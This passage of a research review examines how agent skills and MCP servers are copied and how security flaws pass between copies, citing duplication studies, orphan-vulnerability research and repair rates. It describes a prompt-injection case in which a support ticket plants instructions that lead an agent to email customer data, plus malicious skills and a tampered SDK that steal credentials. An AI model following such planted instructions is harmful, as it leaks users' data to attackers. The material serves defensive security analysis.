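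A stricter measure gives a much lower share. *SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 90,052 SKILL.md files from GitHub by their five-word sequences and found that 26.9% had a near-duplicate at a cut-off of 80% Jaccard similarity. This measure misses paraphrases, so the paper presents its figures as a lower bound.

They also looked for paraphrases in their whole library, which combines these files with skills from other sources. They used seven embedding models, which turn text into numbers meant to represent its meaning. With the same cut-off for every model, the share of near-duplicates ranged from 49% to 93%. The researchers dropped the method after reading the matching pairs and finding different skills on related topics. SkillReuse depends more on shared words, so it may be less prone to this problem, but the result shows how easily a measure meant to find rewritten copies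 can match skills that only share a subject.

Zhu and colleagues also report that 95.3% of the clone pairs join skills by different authors. This is weak evidence that people copy from strangers, because nearly any two skills have different authors. The ten most prolific authors wrote 24.7% of the collection, so at least 94% of randomly chosen pairs would also have different authors. The figure also gives a lot of weight to widely copied skills. A skill held by 50 accounts produces 1,225 pairs between authors, while a skill held by two accounts produces one.

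### The 2.45-fold estimate

Zhu and colleagues use their clone pairs to estimate how many different skills the collection contains. They link every pair and count each connected group as a single "concept". A skill with no clones is a group of its own. This gives 56,043 groups for 137,470 skills, so the collection would look about 2.45 times as large as it really is. They call this estimate conservative.

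Links can form chains, so if skill A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in one group, even if A and C have almost nothing in common. One group contains 61,651 skills, or 45% of the collection, and the estimate counts them all as one skill.

The group has too few links for its members to be versions of one skill. A group of that size has 1.9 billion possible pairs, and a large share of them would be similar if the members were versions of the same skill. The detector found only 1.06 million clone pairs in the entire collection, so even if all of them were in this group, it would have flagged about one in 1,800 of the group's pairs.

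Without the giant group, there are 75,819 skills in 56,042 groups, or about 1.35 skills per group. This ratio can't serve as a corrected estimate for the whole collection, because the giant group surely contains many real clones too. Removing only exact duplicates gives a ratio of 1.17. The true figure is therefore probably between 1.17 and 2.45, but narrowing that range would require a different way of grouping the skills.

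The researchers know that a small change in the cut-off can join groups through chains, and they describe the ratio as the least stable of their results. They also recalculated the ratio without the ten largest accounts, which lowered it to 2.10. This is a useful check on the effect of republishing, but it does not address the chains. The 66.8% figure does not have this weakness, because a skill needs only one direct match to count.

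### Catalogues and forks

The choice of repositories can matter as much as how copying is measured. Gao and colleagues wanted to study ordinary software projects that use skills. After leaving out forks and projects with fewer than ten stars, they had 110,090 skills in 6,876 repositories. They then dropped repositories that described themselves as collections or courses, or had more than 18 skills. This removed 15% of the repositories but 79% of the skills, including 8,187 from a single archive.

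Of the 23,199 remaining skills, 16.0% matched a skill on skills.sh. Most of these were plain copies, with 70.3% of the matched pairs scoring at least 0.99 out of 1 for similarity. The total share of copied skills in these projects is probably higher than 16.0%, because the researchers looked only for skills with at least 20 installs on skills.sh and required matches to have the same name. They would miss a renamed skill or one copied from a colleague's repository.

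The 16.0% figure is the better starting point for estimating how often ordinary projects use a published skill. Anyone scanning every public skill file on GitHub will also encounter all the catalogues, so the 50.5% figure is more relevant to them.

Sha and colleagues found similar differences when they applied one measure to several sources. Near-duplicates made up 26.9% of their general GitHub collection, 65.0% of a set of 932 selected GitHub skills, and 5.4% of the skills from ClawHub, a marketplace for community skills. They attribute the high share in the selected set to its focus on popular skills, which many repositories copy. One skill for making PowerPoint presentations appeared word for word in 41 repositories.

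Forks can nearly double the measured rate of copying. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) searched 10,008 public repositories for identical configuration files, including files such as CLAUDE.md that give a coding agent standing instructions for a project. Most of these files are not agent tools, but developers copy them between projects in much the same way. At first, 18.75% of the files were identical to one in another repository. The share fell to 10.06% after Madatha counted only groups of identical files found in at least two repositories that were not forks, even though only 653 of the repositories were known forks.

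The studies of agent tools treat forks differently. Seddik removed them, as did Gao and colleagues. Destefanis and colleagues kept the few that GitHub's search returned, so their 50.5% would probably be higher if it covered all forks. Kim and colleagues describe no step for removing forks and say that some of their closest matches may be lightly modified forks. Keeping forks makes sense for a security audit, since a fork can contain the same flaw as its parent. Removing them is better for estimating how often developers copy code without leaving a record, because GitHub already records where a fork came from.

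Madatha presents the 10.06% as the duplication rate for agent configurations, but about 80% of the files in that calculation are GitHub Actions workflows, which automate jobs such as testing and releasing software. Only 6,145 of the 30,581 files are instructions or settings for agents. Madatha does not report how many of the 3,075 duplicates were agent files, so the rate for those files could be from zero to about 50%. Madatha also reports that 75.5% of similar pairs span two organisations, but that figure still includes forks, which often belong to a different organisation from the original.

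## How a security flaw passes from one tool to its copies

When a developer copies a tool that has a security flaw, the copy often has the flaw too, but not always. The developer may have copied a version from before the flaw appeared, left out the affected file, or fixed the flaw later. Even if the flaw is still in the code, an attacker may have no way to use it. Showing that a copy puts its users at risk therefore requires separate evidence on each of these four points.

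| Premise | Evidence needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The source had the flaw at the time of copying | The version copied, and the range of versions with the flaw | The copy dates from before the flaw appeared or after the source's authors fixed it |
| The copy included the affected part | The flawed code or instruction in the copy's own files | The developer took other files, or rewrote that part |
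| An attacker can reach the flaw where the copy runs | The tool's settings, its sources of input, and what it can access | The user has disabled the affected function, or only trusted people can send it input |
| Nobody has repaired the copy | The code that is running now | The developer applied the source's fix or wrote a different one |

Few copies come with a record of which version of the source was copied, so it is often hard to prove that the source had the flaw at the time. Flawed code in a copy needs fixing wherever it came from, but its history matters for showing that the copy inherited the flaw and for working out which other copies may have it.

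A similarity score can't show whether a copy contains the flawed code. A security fix may change only a line or two, so a repaired copy and an unrepaired one can have almost the same score. Two versions can also share a flaw when their score is low. The two versions of `idor-testing` have a code score of zero, but any mistake in the original code could have moved to the new files with it.

Whether an attacker can reach the flaw depends on the installation as well as the code. Suppose two people run the same flawed database server. One uses it alone on a laptop to query a table of public train times. The other connects it to customer records and has an agent process messages from strangers. Only the second person faces much risk. If the flaw is in a skill, the agent must also load the skill and then follow the flawed instruction or run the flawed script before an attacker can reach the flaw.

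Many reported flaws cannot be exploited. The security company Trend Micro used AI to look for vulnerabilities in more than 19,000 MCP server repositories. *Hunt Them All* reports that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities the AI identified were exploitable. Some of the others were probably false alarms rather than real flaws that attackers could not reach, so this figure does not measure reachability alone.

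### Inherited, added and removed flaws

A flaw is inherited if it was in the source when the code was copied and is still in the copy, whether or not anyone can exploit it.

An added flaw is one that the person making the copy introduced, by mistake or on purpose. The source doesn't have it, so warnings about the source won't cover it and updates to the source won't fix it. If someone then copies the altered version, the new copy inherits the flaw.

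A removed flaw was in the source but is absent from the copy because a developer changed the code. The developer may have fixed the flaw deliberately or deleted the affected function for an unrelated reason. The same edit can also introduce a new flaw.

Two tools can also have the same kind of flaw without any copying. OSV's *GHSA 4j28 22qp rjcf* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes an SQL injection flaw in an MCP server called sqlite-mcp. Anthropic's server for the same kind of database also had an SQL injection flaw, but that similarity alone is not evidence that one developer copied the other.

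### The flaw in Anthropic's SQLite server

Anthropic published an MCP server for SQLite, a small database program that keeps its data in a single file. It was one of Anthropic's reference servers, which are examples that show developers how to use the protocol. The server lets an agent read and change a database with commands in SQL, the standard database language.

Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes an SQL injection flaw in this server. SQL injection happens when a program puts outside text directly into a database command and part of that text runs as a command. The usual fix is a parameterised query, which sends the text separately so that the database treats it only as data.

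Since the server is supposed to run commands that the agent writes, the flaw matters mainly when the agent builds a command out of text from a stranger. In Trend Micro's example, customers send tickets to a support desk through a web form. An attacker could use a ticket to place hidden instructions in the database, where an agent would later read them as part of an ordinary ticket. If that agent could also send email, it might follow the instructions and send customer data to the attacker.

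Trend Micro reported the flaw privately to Anthropic on 11 June 2025. The server's maintainers had archived it on 29 May, a date that Datadog's *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) also gives. Anthropic replied that the flaw was out of scope because the repository was an archived demonstration. Trend Micro found no plan for a fix. In its notice on the archive, Model Context Protocol lists SQLite among the servers, offers no security guarantees, and rules out future security updates.

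The maintainers had heard about a related weakness earlier. The server's tool for changing data accepted kinds of command it was never meant to run, and on 9 April *Fix* (eilonc-dev, 2025) proposed a stricter check. A maintainer labelled the proposal a bug but closed it on 29 May without adopting it because the server had moved to the archive.

There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's answer. Trend Micro itself notes that the code was clearly advertised as a reference implementation and not meant for production. Model Context Protocol's later *Security Policy* excludes all the reference servers from vulnerability reporting on the same grounds. However, it also describes them as educational examples for developers building their own servers. Many developers will learn from the examples by copying them, so a flaw there may well spread further than a flaw in an ordinary project. A notice on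 the archive also doesn't help anyone who copied the server months earlier and has no reason to go back.

The evidence is stronger for some of the four premises than for others. Trend Micro examined the source and found the flaw, although its report does not say which version introduced it. Anyone who forked the whole repository while it contained the server also copied the affected file. But the report identifies no fork in which an attacker could reach the flaw, since the support desk is Trend Micro's own illustration. Trend Micro also did not check how many forks had repaired the code.

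At least one copy no longer has the flaw, if its developer's account is right. The post *SQLite MCP Server (Upgraded)* (2025) announces a server derived from Anthropic's, with tests for SQL injection and, from September 2025, a way to pass values separately from commands.

### What the fork count measures

Trend Micro says the SQLite server was forked over 5,000 times and its unpatched code is now inside thousands of agents, many of them probably in production. The fork count is about right, but it doesn't support the claim about agents.

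GitHub counts forks of a whole repository, and the SQLite server was one folder in a repository called `servers`. On 5 May 2025, the open-source index ecosyste.ms recorded 4,817 forks of `servers`, whose front page then listed 20 reference servers. MCP Servers' marketplace listing, *Sqlite*, gives 5,900 forks, also for the whole repository. These counts would include anyone who forked the repository only for the Google Maps or Slack server.

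Many of these people may have forked the repository without wanting any of its servers. The same front page had a long list of links to servers by other developers, who could ask to have theirs added. Model Context Protocol's *Contributing to MCP Servers* told contributors to fork the repository first, even if they only wanted to add a link. Each of those forks contained the flawed code, but its owner may never have run it.

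The number of forks also kept rising after the SQLite server moved to the archive. legost.in's *MCP Servers* gives 10,968 forks in June 2026, more than twice the figure from May 2025. Anyone who forked the repository after the move would have the SQLite server only in the version history, if at all.

However, a fork count misses many copies of the code. The server was also available as a package on PyPI, the main package collection for Python. The latest version listed in Model Context Protocol's *A simple SQLite MCP server* is 2025.4.25, which is older than Trend Micro's report. Installing the package doesn't create a fork, and neither does pasting the code into another project. A single fork can also run on hundreds of machines in one company. The number of vulnerable deployments could therefore be far below 5,000 or above it.

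A fork can be safer than its source. The same repository contained the reference server for PostgreSQL, another database program. The server was supposed to let agents read a database without changing it, but Datadog, a company that makes monitoring software, found a way around the restriction. The software company Zed Industries applied Datadog's fix to its own fork on 9 April 2025 and released a corrected version the same day. The source repository had the flaw until 29 May, and even then its maintainers did not release the fix as a package. In August, people were still downloading the flawed package about 21,000 times a week. Counting every fork of the repository as vulnerable would have wrongly included Zed's and missed those downloads.

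### Replicated packages on PyPI

The best evidence on how often copies keep a flaw comes from ordinary Python software. In *Uncovering Similar but Different Packages in PyPI and Potential Security Threats*, Park, Han and Woo (2026) took a random sample of 200,737 packages, about 30% of PyPI in August 2025. They searched it for replicated packages, meaning new packages made from a substantial part of an existing one.

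Comparing the full code of every pair would have taken too long. They first used a language model for code to turn each function into a list of 256 numbers, then averaged these lists to get one for each package. A clustering program grouped packages with similar lists, and the researchers compared files only within those groups. They scored each pair as follows:

similarity = (identical files + 0.5 × modified files) / (identical + modified + added + deleted files)

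Suppose a package has ten files. Someone copies eight unchanged, modifies one, drops one, and adds two new files. The score is (8 + 0.5) / (8 + 1 + 2 + 1), or about 0.71. The study counted a package as a replica if it scored at least 0.5, and as highly replicated if it scored at least 0.9.

To test this method, the researchers labelled 3,086 pairs of packages as replicas or not, using fixed rules for the clear cases and judgement for the rest. About 92% of the pairs the method flagged were replicas, and it found 77% of the replicas in the set. The 77% figure is probably too high for PyPI as a whole, because the set contained only pairs that had already passed the clustering step and scored above 0.1.

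For the security part of the study, the researchers started with 1,072 packages that had at least one publicly known vulnerability and found 543 replicas of them in the sample. They checked whether each replica came from a vulnerable version, then compared its code with the official fix by hand to see whether the flawed code was still there. Only 256 of the 543 met both conditions.

So more than half of the replicas of these packages did not have the flaw. Some were copied from versions that the original authors had already fixed. Park and colleagues do not report how many others lost the flaw through a later edit. If they had relied on similarity alone, their count of vulnerable packages would have more than doubled.

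The 256 packages contained 383 different known vulnerabilities. Several packages often shared the same one, so there were 1,025 instances in all, or about four per package. Of the instances with a severity rating, 35% were high or critical. One package contained an unchanged function from Gradio, a Python library for building web interfaces. The function has a flaw that lets an attacker copy files without permission.

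The researchers ran two widely used scanners, Safety and DependencyTrack. Safety detected four of the 256 and DependencyTrack detected one, because both rely on package names and versions, and the replicas had new names and versions.

The study provides less evidence about whether attackers can reach these flaws. Park and colleagues state that vulnerable code is not necessarily exploitable. They began with the most downloaded packages, reported ten cases in which they could trigger the flaw, and received confirmation for two. The other eight reports may still be correct, because the researchers often got no reply. The study found inherited flaws in 256 packages, but the number that put users at risk is unknown.

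These were general Python packages, so the 47% that kept a flaw may not apply to agent tools. Copied MCP servers might keep flaws more often if the original has never been fixed, as with the SQLite server. The scanners' failure is more likely to apply to agent tools, because people republish those under new names too.

### Malicious code added to a copy

Park and colleagues also studied flaws added on purpose. They compared 3,883 versions of known malicious packages with popular packages and found that 186 (4.8%) were replicas. All but six called functions that did not appear in the original.

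One copy imitated a software kit for Alibaba's cloud service. The attacker left 144 of the kit's 146 files unchanged and altered the other two, adding code to send the access keys for users' cloud accounts to an outside address. The copy's similarity score is (144 + 0.5 × 2) / 146, or 0.993. A score that high would normally suggest a faithful copy, but the original was safe and this copy was malicious.

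The same has happened with skills. In January 2026, a campaign known as ClawHavoc placed more than 1,200 malicious skills in the marketplace of OpenClaw, an AI agent. Zhu and colleagues searched the skills they had collected from the SkillsMP marketplace for the campaign's malware. They decoded disguised installation commands, checked them against an internet address the attackers were known to use, and confirmed that 22 different skills would install Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords and other data.

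Many of these skills closely matched other skills, with clone scores of 0.94 to 0.96. But the matching skills usually contained only the legitimate text, such as the description and working instructions, and not the command that installed the malware. Only three links in the clone graph joined two skills that both contained that command.

The simplest explanation is that the attackers copied other people's useful skills and inserted a malicious command, although clone scores can't show who copied whom. If so, the original developers did nothing wrong. A marketplace that removed every close match to a malicious skill would mostly delete harmless ones, possibly including the originals. These matches are still useful for deciding which skills to inspect first.

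The 22 skills came from three accounts, and one skill appeared under two of them with the same malicious command. Someone could have copied the already infected skill, in which case the second copy inherited the malicious code. One attacker could also have used both accounts, and the published evidence doesn't show which happened.

The count of 22 is probably too low for the collection, because the search covered only one campaign's malware, hidden in one particular way, and would have missed a command hidden differently. The 22 are also not a share of the 1,200, which were in another marketplace.

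### MCP servers republished without permission

A person who republishes someone else's server could add malicious code, but republishing alone doesn't show that they have. On 23 March 2026, CSCSoftware, which develops the MCP server AiDex, published a complaint about this, titled *Security Advisory* (2026). AiDex indexes a user's source code so that an agent can search it.

According to the complaint, an organisation using the name iflow-mcp forked hundreds of open-source MCP servers, published them as its own packages on npm and PyPI, and offered them through its own marketplace. CSCSoftware says nobody contacted the original authors. The republished version of AiDex had "cscsoftware" in its package name, so a user could easily have mistaken it for an official release.

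In the advisory, CSCSoftware calls the practice an attack vector and rates its severity as high, but says it had not yet confirmed whether the republished AiDex contained any changes beyond the repackaging. It also presents no evidence that the other servers were tampered with. Both versions of AiDex were on npm, so comparing their files would have been an obvious next step. Without that comparison, the advisory documents republishing on a large scale, but an added flaw is only a possibility.

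Someone who installs the republished package still has to trust a company they may know nothing about, both for the code they run today and for every later update. Even if the first version is harmless, the publisher, or someone who steals the publisher's password, could make the next one malicious. A malicious update to AiDex could read private source code and any passwords stored with it.

Even an honest republisher can pass on flaws. If one of those hundreds of servers had a vulnerability when it was forked, the copy has it too, and a public warning may name only the original.

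## Whether a fix at the source reaches the copies

When developers fix a security flaw, they change only their own files. Anyone who copied those files earlier still has the old version, and has to learn of the fix and apply it. Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2022), in *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software*, use the term "orphan vulnerability" for a flaw that survives in copied code after another project, usually the source, has fixed it. The forks of Anthropic's SQLite server are a different case, because Anthropic never fixed the original.

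An orphan vulnerability can be more dangerous than a flaw nobody has found. By the time a fix is public, attackers may know how to exploit the flaw, and they can look for projects that still have it.

### The zlib code in PointCloudLibrary

The flaw that PointCloudLibrary (PCL) copied from zlib was a small shortcut in the code that unpacks compressed data. It moved a pointer (a stored memory address) outside the array it belonged to. The C language doesn't define what happens then, so the program might work normally or misbehave. Adler removed the shortcut from zlib on 21 September 2016, after a security audit recommended the change (Adler, 2016, *File zlib-bnc1003579.patch of Package zlib.6143*).

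PCL's copy kept the shortcut until March 2025. On 2 March, a GitHub user called tabudz submitted the same change to PCL, and a maintainer accepted it the next day. The gap was about eight and a half years, which He and colleagues round up to nearly nine. The maintainers probably hadn't known about the flaw, since they took only a day to accept the patch.

A dependency scanner would not have warned them, because PCL's manifest did not list the copied zlib code. In May 2025, the flaw in PCL got its own entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). A scanner can now look for PCL by name, though it would still miss a third project that had copied the file from PCL. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-4638 Detail*, PCL has used the zlib installed on the user's system by default since version 1.14.0, so the flaw affects only people who run an older version or have changed that setting. Singapore's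 government technology agency rated the flaw's severity 9.2 out of 10, but neither the entry nor the patch describes a working attack.

PCL is one of many projects with vulnerable copied code. Reid and colleagues looked at four known flaws in widely copied code, including the image library libpng and the encryption library OpenSSL. They found thousands of vulnerable projects that were not forks of the originals. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for warning developers about vulnerable dependencies, did not report the flaws in any of them.

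### Tracing vulnerable files through World of Code

To find such copies, researchers need to search nearly all public code at once. World of Code, an archive for this purpose, collects the version histories of projects on GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and other sites. *World of Code* (2020) presents cross-referencing between projects as a main design goal. *Bridge* (2026), which used the May 2024 version to track changes in software libraries, reports that it contained more than 4.7 billion commits and 19.6 billion distinct file contents from 234 million repositories.

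The archive identifies each file by a hash of its contents. One index links each hash to every commit that contains the matching file, and another links each commit to its project. A researcher with one vulnerable file can therefore list the public projects that have ever held an exact copy. A third index links each version of a file to the one before it, so the researcher can also check whether a project later replaced the vulnerable version.

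He and colleagues started from a dataset of 15,732 publicly known vulnerabilities, with the affected files from just before and just after each fix. They searched the archive for commits that had copied a vulnerable version into another project, and found 17,314. Of the 13,418 with severity scores, 80.2% were high or critical.

About 88% of the 17,314 commits added vendored libraries. A language model categorised the commits, having agreed with human coders on 82% of a test sample. Vendored libraries made up only 7% of the researchers' general sample of copying.

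Part of that contrast comes from the choice of vulnerabilities. The study included only flaws that had a public identifier and a fix that the dataset's makers could find. Flaws in well-known libraries are much more likely to meet both conditions than flaws in starter templates or student homework. He and colleagues acknowledge that their data over-represent well-indexed projects where security matters. The 88% is good evidence that vendored libraries carry many known flaws, but not that other kinds of copy are safe.

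The count of 17,314 is also probably much too low. The search required an exact match with the version that the fix replaced, so it missed edited copies and copies of older vulnerable versions. Reid, Rahkema and Walden (2023) instead searched World of Code for every version of a file from before its fix. They began with only 3,615 vulnerabilities but found more than three million copied files in over 700,000 projects. Their count could be too high, because some of the older versions may predate the flaw.

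### Repair rates and delays

He and colleagues then checked what happened to the copies. They could not tell from hashes alone whether a changed file was still vulnerable, so they counted repairs in two ways, one too strict and one too generous.

| Kind of copy | Commits | Exact fixed file later appeared | Vulnerable file later changed | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendored library | 15,163 | 44.2% | 83.3% | 677 days |
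| Fork or other copy kept in step with a source | 1,751 | 70.8% | 86.5% | 508 days |
| Other | 400 | 62.8% | 84.5% | 267 days |
| All | 17,314 | 47.3% | 83.7% | 640 days |

The strict count includes a copy only if the project later contained a file identical to the source's fixed version. It misses copies that developers fixed by hand. It can also miss copies that developers updated straight to a later release in which the file had changed again.

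The generous count includes any copy in which the vulnerable file later changed. Some of those changes, such as a corrected comment or a new feature, had nothing to do with the flaw. The true repair rate for these copies should therefore lie between 47% and 84%, and nothing in the study suggests that the middle of that range is more likely. About 16% of the copies had not changed, so they almost certainly still had the flaw.

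The median delay of 640 days covers only the 13,585 commits for which the researchers could date both the source's fix and a later change to the copy. It leaves out the copies that never changed. When those are included, fewer than half of the 17,314 had changed within 640 days of the fix. The delay also depends on the same generous measure, so some of the changes it counts were not repairs. However, the delay starts at the source's fix even if a developer copied the old file a year later, which makes some maintainers look slower than they were.

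Other evidence suggests that most copies are fixed at a rate far below 47%. Reid, Rahkema and Walden found that only 1.3% of the orphan vulnerabilities in their much larger collection had ever been fixed. The difference may come from how He and colleagues chose their copies. A project that holds the last version before a fix has often been keeping up with its source, so it is probably more likely than most to take the fix too. Neither study tested this explanation, but the range of 47% to 84% should not be applied to copied code in general.

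Users can wait months for a security fix even when maintainers copy it promptly. GDAL, a library for geographic data, includes a copy of the image library LibTIFF. GDAL's developers copied in a security fix from LibTIFF within three days, but He and colleagues report that the fix took at least 61 days to reach the 20,768 repositories that depend on GDAL.

These results come from open-source software in general. MCP servers are ordinary programs, so their copies may well behave similarly. Skills are less like ordinary programs because they consist mostly of instructions, and few of their flaws are likely to be listed in a public database that would let researchers repeat this kind of search.

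### Whether copied skills change with their source

In the largest study of how copied skills change, Seddik used git history to date and link the copies. For each week, he grouped the repositories that held the same version of a skill. When any copy in a group changed, he checked whether every member had moved to the same new version. This happened in only 11.1% of cases. The share was the same for every observation window he tried, so slow updating does not seem to explain the low share.

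A change was more likely to reach every copy if one person or organisation owned them all. Single ownership raised the odds 3.32-fold, after allowing for the size of the group, the platform and the content. In terms of probability, a change with a 10% chance of reaching every copy in a group with several owners would have about a 27% chance in a group with one owner.

The 11.1% figure can make copies look more neglected than they are. One repository that hasn't updated is enough to fail the test, even if 49 others have. The test also counts changes people make to their own copies for their own purposes, which nobody else has reason to adopt.

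Seddik measures more directly how often a copy follows a later edit of its source, and puts the rate at 20.9%. Examining the repositories only once would have given a rate about 3.3 times lower, because an updated copy looks just like a fresh copy of the new version. The 20.9% still depends on identifying the right source, which is difficult without installation records. If a copy is matched to the wrong repository, it may be counted as out of date even though it follows its real source.

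Gao and colleagues studied the same question in a smaller set of skills that they had matched to the skills.sh directory. Of 2,462 copies of software-engineering skills, 1,295 (53%) never changed after they were added to a project. For 40.2% of these unchanged copies, the source had changed since, so about 520 copies had missed an update.

Another 689 copies had changed locally and also had a source that changed. Of these, 429 (62.3%) had diverged from the source instead of taking in its update, and the other 260 matched the new version. Those 260 are roughly 21% of the about 1,210 copies whose source had changed. This is very close to Seddik's figure, but the closeness is partly luck because the two studies chose and linked their copies differently.

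Even this 21% may be too high for small but important edits, because Gao and colleagues counted a copy as matching its source if the texts were at least 99% similar. If a one-line change fixed a flaw in a long skill, a copy without the fix could still count as a match.

Neither study measured security patching, because both counted edits of all kinds. People may ignore a reworded example but act quickly on a fix that prevents password theft. They may also miss the fix because it arrives among dozens of minor edits with no warning attached. Seddik's comparison of the 20.9% with the 47% to 84% for copied code files is of little use, because the first figure covers any edit to a skill, while the second covers known vulnerabilities in selected code files over a much longer period. The skill format dates only from October 2025, and the histories that Gao and colleagues used end in May 2026, so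 they cover far less time than the 640 days that repairs typically took in ordinary code.

An outdated skill can do harm even without a security flaw. A person reading old installation instructions may see that they no longer make sense, as Gao and colleagues note, but an agent may simply carry them out.

### Copies that people have adapted

A copy is harder to update once its owner has changed it. In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) collected 1,126 sets of changes from forks of six popular skill repositories. About 80% of them altered SKILL.md, the same file that a fix to a skill's instructions would change. Overwriting it with the new version would erase the owner's changes, so somebody has to combine the two by hand. In 11.5% of cases, the changes included a translation, so the owner would also have to translate the fix.

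Adaptation can also add risks that a fix at the source won't cover. In 18.6% of the sets, the added lines matched a pattern the researchers considered security-sensitive, most often a reference to passwords or other private files. These matches only show where a reviewer should look, because the search rules were written for program code and could also match a line telling the agent never to read a password file. Seddik also found that most such lines replaced content of the same kind in the original, so the adapted skill was not necessarily riskier.

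The study by Wu and colleagues can't show how common adaptation is, because they kept only forks with relevant changes and more than 60% of their examples came from a single repository. But of the 67,264 forks they found before filtering, about 90% had received no new commits more than five minutes after they were created. Those forks were out of date unless the source had also stayed the same. Many are probably bookmarks that nobody runs, so this is not a count of people at risk.

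### Frozen copies and automatic updates

A copy that never changes misses fixes, but it is also protected from whatever goes wrong at the source later. Gao and colleagues cite earlier research on npm, where a single package could reach more than 100,000 others. An attacker who took over one maintainer's account could therefore spread malicious code widely, but it would not reach someone with an older copy of the code.

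Ordinary updates can also add risk. Seddik found that modified copies of skills gained the ability to run commands more often than they lost it. The increase came from adopting other versions of the skill, while the owners' own edits added and removed the ability about equally often. The ability to run commands is often useful and isn't itself a flaw, but it lets an attacker do more if the skill has a flaw.

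Even an update meant to improve security may not do so. In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined 876 commits that developers made to improve a skill's security. They ran two security scanners on each skill before and after the change and compared the number of serious warnings.

| Scanner | Fewer serious warnings | No change | More serious warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
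| Cisco | 15.2% | 72.3% | 12.5% |
| Snyk | 10.8% | 81.8% | 7.3% |

These numbers depend on the scanners as much as on the fixes. A scanner may miss a real improvement, and it might even flag new safety instructions because they mention passwords or dangerous commands. The results are a reason to read an update before installing it, but they don't show that one security fix in ten makes a skill more dangerous.

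Whether a frozen copy is riskier than automatic updates depends on the tool. A frozen copy with no known flaw, used on trusted data, may be safer left alone. One with a published flaw gets more dangerous if attackers learn to exploit it, and its owner may never hear about the problem. Automatic updates deliver the fix quickly, but they deliver a malicious version just as quickly, before anyone has time to notice it.

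Pinning a version and setting up alerts partly avoids both problems. The user's project records exactly which version it uses and keeps that version until the user approves another, while a program alerts the user to any new release at the source. Seddik recommends that platforms distribute skills as references to specific versions instead of copies, and Gao and colleagues advise users to set up alerts for changes at the source.

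With this arrangement, PCL's maintainers could have learned of the zlib fix in 2016. If an attacker took over the source, users would keep the safe version while they reviewed the new one, and others might discover the attack during that time. This protection depends on somebody reading the changes. A user who approves every alert without reading them is in effect updating automatically after a short delay. Pinning also doesn't help if the pinned version is already malicious.

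Alerts also don't guarantee that anyone will act. The finding that 81.5% of systems had neglected dependencies comes from software that already had declared versions. He et al. describe those dependencies as vulnerable, while Reid, Rahkema and Walden call them outdated, which is a weaker claim. In the same study, 69% of the developers interviewed said they had not known about their vulnerable dependencies. An alert could help those developers, but not the ones who knew and left the old version in place. Reid and colleagues also sent finished patches to projects with orphan vulnerabilities, but only a small share accepted them. The projects that remained vulnerable tended to be less active, so some may have had nobody left to respond.

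For skills, the alerts would also need to separate security fixes from other changes. A notice that a skill has changed could mean a corrected spelling mistake or a closed security hole, and users who receive many notices about minor corrections may stop reading them. He and colleagues propose a scanner that compares the hashes of a project's files with a list of known vulnerable files. It would work even if nobody had recorded where a file came from, and would raise an alarm only for a known flaw. But someone would first have to compile that list for skills, and a single edit to a copied file would hide it from the scanner.

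## Unsafe patterns and defaults that repeat across tools

Many agent tools share risky patterns, such as accepting input without checking it, that a list of known flaws would not cover. Whether these patterns cause harm depends on where the tool runs and who can access it.

A habit or default setting of this kind is an unsafe pattern, and it becomes a vulnerability only in a tool where an attacker can exploit it. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of programming mistakes, uses the same distinction. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness as a mistake or condition that could leave a system open to attack in the right circumstances.

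### The same code on a laptop and on a public server

| Pattern | On a private machine | On a public server |
|---|---|---|
| A tool passes its input unchecked to a shell, the program that runs typed commands | The owner could type the same commands anyway | Strangers may be able to run commands on the server |
| A network service has no authentication | Usually only programs on that machine can connect | Anyone who finds the address can use it |
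| The code contains a password or access key | Only the owner can read it | An intruder can read it, and so can everyone else if the code is public |
| The agent has permission in advance to run certain commands | The owner doesn't have to approve routine steps | A stranger's message may lead the agent to run them without anyone being asked |

Local MCP servers usually communicate over stdio, a direct channel between a program and whatever started it. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends stdio for local servers because then only the client can reach them. If a local server uses HTTP, it recommends restricting access, for example with an authorisation token.

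A tool that runs any command it receives over stdio gives nobody new powers when a developer uses it on her own laptop. If she later puts the tool's server on a public address with no password, the same code lets anyone run commands on that machine.

LangFlow, an IBM-owned program for building AI workflows, is meant for local use, but OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports more than 915 installations on the public internet. Copying makes it easier for local tools to end up on public servers, because an author who wrote a tool for a laptop may never have said so, and the person who copies it can't see that assumption in the code.

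A private machine isn't always safe either. In a DNS rebinding attack, a malicious web page makes its own address point to the visitor's computer, so the browser lets the page send requests to a server running there. An agent on a private machine can also bring in a stranger's text itself, as in Trend Micro's support-desk example.

### How common the patterns are

The earliest large survey, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025), is now mostly of historical interest. It examined 1,899 open-source servers, 343 from the official collection and the rest from elsewhere on GitHub. SonarQube, a general code scanner, found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them. The most common was an exposed password or key, in 3.6%. A second scanner, built for MCP, found tool poisoning (tools that could manipulate the model into harmful actions) in 5.5%.

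In 2026, Kumar and colleagues found at least one weakness in 191 of 222 Python servers (86.0%), about twelve times the earlier share. This doesn't mean that servers had become twelve times worse. They used CodeQL and Joern, two programs that trace how data moves through code, and added searches based on CWE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. They counted a server if it had at least one finding that matched an entry in the catalogue.

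The study also treated the client as untrusted. That makes sense for a public server, but on a laptop the client is usually the owner's own agent. A language model helped check the findings, but none of the four stages tested an attack, so the study goes beyond its evidence when it calls the weaknesses exploitable. Its risk scores combine the catalogue's general ratings with the number of findings, so a weakness gets the same rating on a private laptop as on a public server.

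Trend Micro checked more thoroughly for false alarms. In its sweep of 19,077 repositories, an AI agent flagged 17,558 possible vulnerabilities, and a second pass with a stricter prompt kept just over 15,000. The researchers gave a random sample of 2,287 to an agent using a different model, which kept 438. They read those 438 themselves and judged 93 exploitable, or 4.1% of the sample.

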